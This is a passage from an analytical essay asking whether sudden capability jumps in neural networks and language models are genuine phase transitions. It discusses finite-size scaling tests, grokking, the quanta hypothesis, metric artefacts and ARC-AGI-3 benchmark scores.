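If finite-size scaling holds, the range over which the transition occurs shrinks as $N^{-1/\nu}$, and the curves for all model sizes fall on one curve, $F$, when the axes are rescaled. A test would need models that differ only in size. The suite in *Latent Object Permanence* mixes Qwen, Gemma and Llama models, which also differ in their training data.

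The point where the change happens may also shift, which can look like sharpening. Suppose a small model learns a skill between 1,000 and 2,000 examples and a large one between 100 and 200. The large model's range is ten times narrower, but both models learn the skill as the number of examples doubles. In a real transition, the range would have to narrow relative to the number of examples at which it occurs.

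### Tests on small networks

Researchers have run tests of this kind on small networks. *Phase transitions from linear to nonlinear information processing in neural networks* (2025) varies the strength of the input signal. As the network grows, the transition moves toward weaker signals, but it sharpens faster than it moves, so it may become discontinuous in an infinite network. *Transition of AI Models in dependence of noise* (2025) adds noise until a model's accuracy breaks down, and finds that this happens over a narrower range of noise in networks with more units.

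A good collapse of the curves can still be weak evidence. *Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks* (2026) measures the loss of networks of several sizes as more of each network is pruned. The rescaled curves agree, but two scaling formulas fit about equally well. One is the usual power law with $\nu$ of at least 8, which means a network has to be at least 256 times as large for the transition to become half as wide. Few experiments cover such a range.

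*Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (2026) studies grokking in modular arithmetic and treats the modulus, rather than the number of units, as the system size. Across 350 runs with 500 units each, test accuracy rose over a shorter stretch of training when the modulus was larger. The curves for different moduli collapsed best at $\nu$ between 1.39 and 1.50, close to the predicted 1.44. At the predicted value, doubling the modulus narrows the transition by 38 per cent. Much as in the Hopfield example, the problem grew while the network stayed the same size.

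None of these tests uses the capability scores of large language models, and there seems to be no published test that does. The closest is Du and colleagues' plot of scores against loss, where loss can serve as the control parameter. If the corner at a loss of 2.2 sharpened with model size, the curves for models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters should differ near it, but they look like one curve. This is weak evidence against a physical transition, though the scores are noisy near chance and Du and colleagues were not looking for the effect.

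The experiments by Zhao and colleagues could become a better test. The share of successful runs behaves like the share of magnets that point up in a weak field. As the field reverses, that share goes from nearly none to nearly all, more abruptly in larger magnets. The researchers would need to measure how the share of successful runs changes with the share of MMLU questions for perhaps five model sizes. They have two so far, and they trained the larger one for more passes through the data.

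### Metric, missing component or reorganization

A capability jump that comes from the metric is evidence about the test. We can identify such a jump by rescoring the same outputs with a different metric, as Schaeffer and colleagues did.

A jump can also occur because the model lacks one component of a skill. Eric Michaud and colleagues suggest that language consists of many separate subtasks, or quanta, and that larger networks learn more of them. If a task needs five quanta and a model has a 50, 80 or 95 per cent chance of having each, its chance of having all five is 3, 33 or 77 per cent. The arithmetic is the same as for five tokens, but a smoother score might not remove this jump, because the weaker model actually cannot do the task.

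In the MMLU experiment, guessing gives 25 per cent, so a model that goes from zero to 25 has learned only to answer with one of the four letters. The jump is real and shows up in the loss, but the gain is trivial. The format is unlikely to explain the threshold at 2.2, because Du and colleagues saw smooth progress on RACE, a reading test with a similar format. Researchers can look for a missing component by supplying it. Charlie Snell and colleagues found that some abilities appear in smaller models after fine-tuning on the task, which suggests that the models had the capacity but had seen too few examples. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes Lu and colleagues, who think the supposedly emergent abilities come from a combination of learning from the prompt, memory and knowledge of language.

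Adding a component leaves the rest of the model unchanged, and the model's behaviour needs no new description. Anderson's kind of change would require the network to reorganize, so that variables that were previously useless for describing it now predict its behaviour. Zhao and colleagues report one possible example. They trained transformers to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?". The training examples fit two rules. One moves the main auxiliary verb, which is correct in English, and the other depends only on word order. On test sentences where the rules disagree, networks with three layers were right about 70 per cent of the time, so they followed neither rule consistently. With six layers, most runs scored 100 per cent and some scored zero.

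A network that always follows the wrong rule is as easy to describe as one that always follows the right one. One sentence replaces a long list of cases for either network, but average accuracy would hide this consistency. Test scores alone don't show that the networks use a rule internally. Showing that would take interventions like the ones Li and Webb made when they swapped the roles of words. Finding out whether the change sharpens would require testing more depths.

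GPT-3's addition scores are not enough to tell a missing component from a reorganization. The power law fits its three largest models without a break, but a network could still have reorganized between 13 and 175 billion parameters, where there is no GPT-3 model to examine.

### Jumps over time

More recent jumps are even harder to interpret. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of interactive environments, all of which humans can solve. When it was released in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5 per cent, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September. Over the same months, Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, kept to its trend, which Epoch AI puts at about 14 points a year since September 2024. The best score on the index rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August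 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra.

A steep rise on one test is compatible with a steady index, just as a jump in addition was compatible with a smooth loss. How sudden the rise looks also depends on the scale. As odds, the three ARC-AGI-3 scores are about 1 to 199, 1 to 2.3 and 1.7 to 1. The odds of success therefore roughly tripled every month until July and grew no faster after that. Three scores from different models are too few to establish a trend, but they do not show a sudden break either.

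Both series show change over time, and neither shows what happens when only the network's size changes. Developers also change the data, the training methods and the software around a model. On the day of its release, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 when the ARC Prize Foundation ran it with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The 62.7 per cent came from the foundation's standard software. The model was the same size both times, so the extra 37 points came from the software outside the network.
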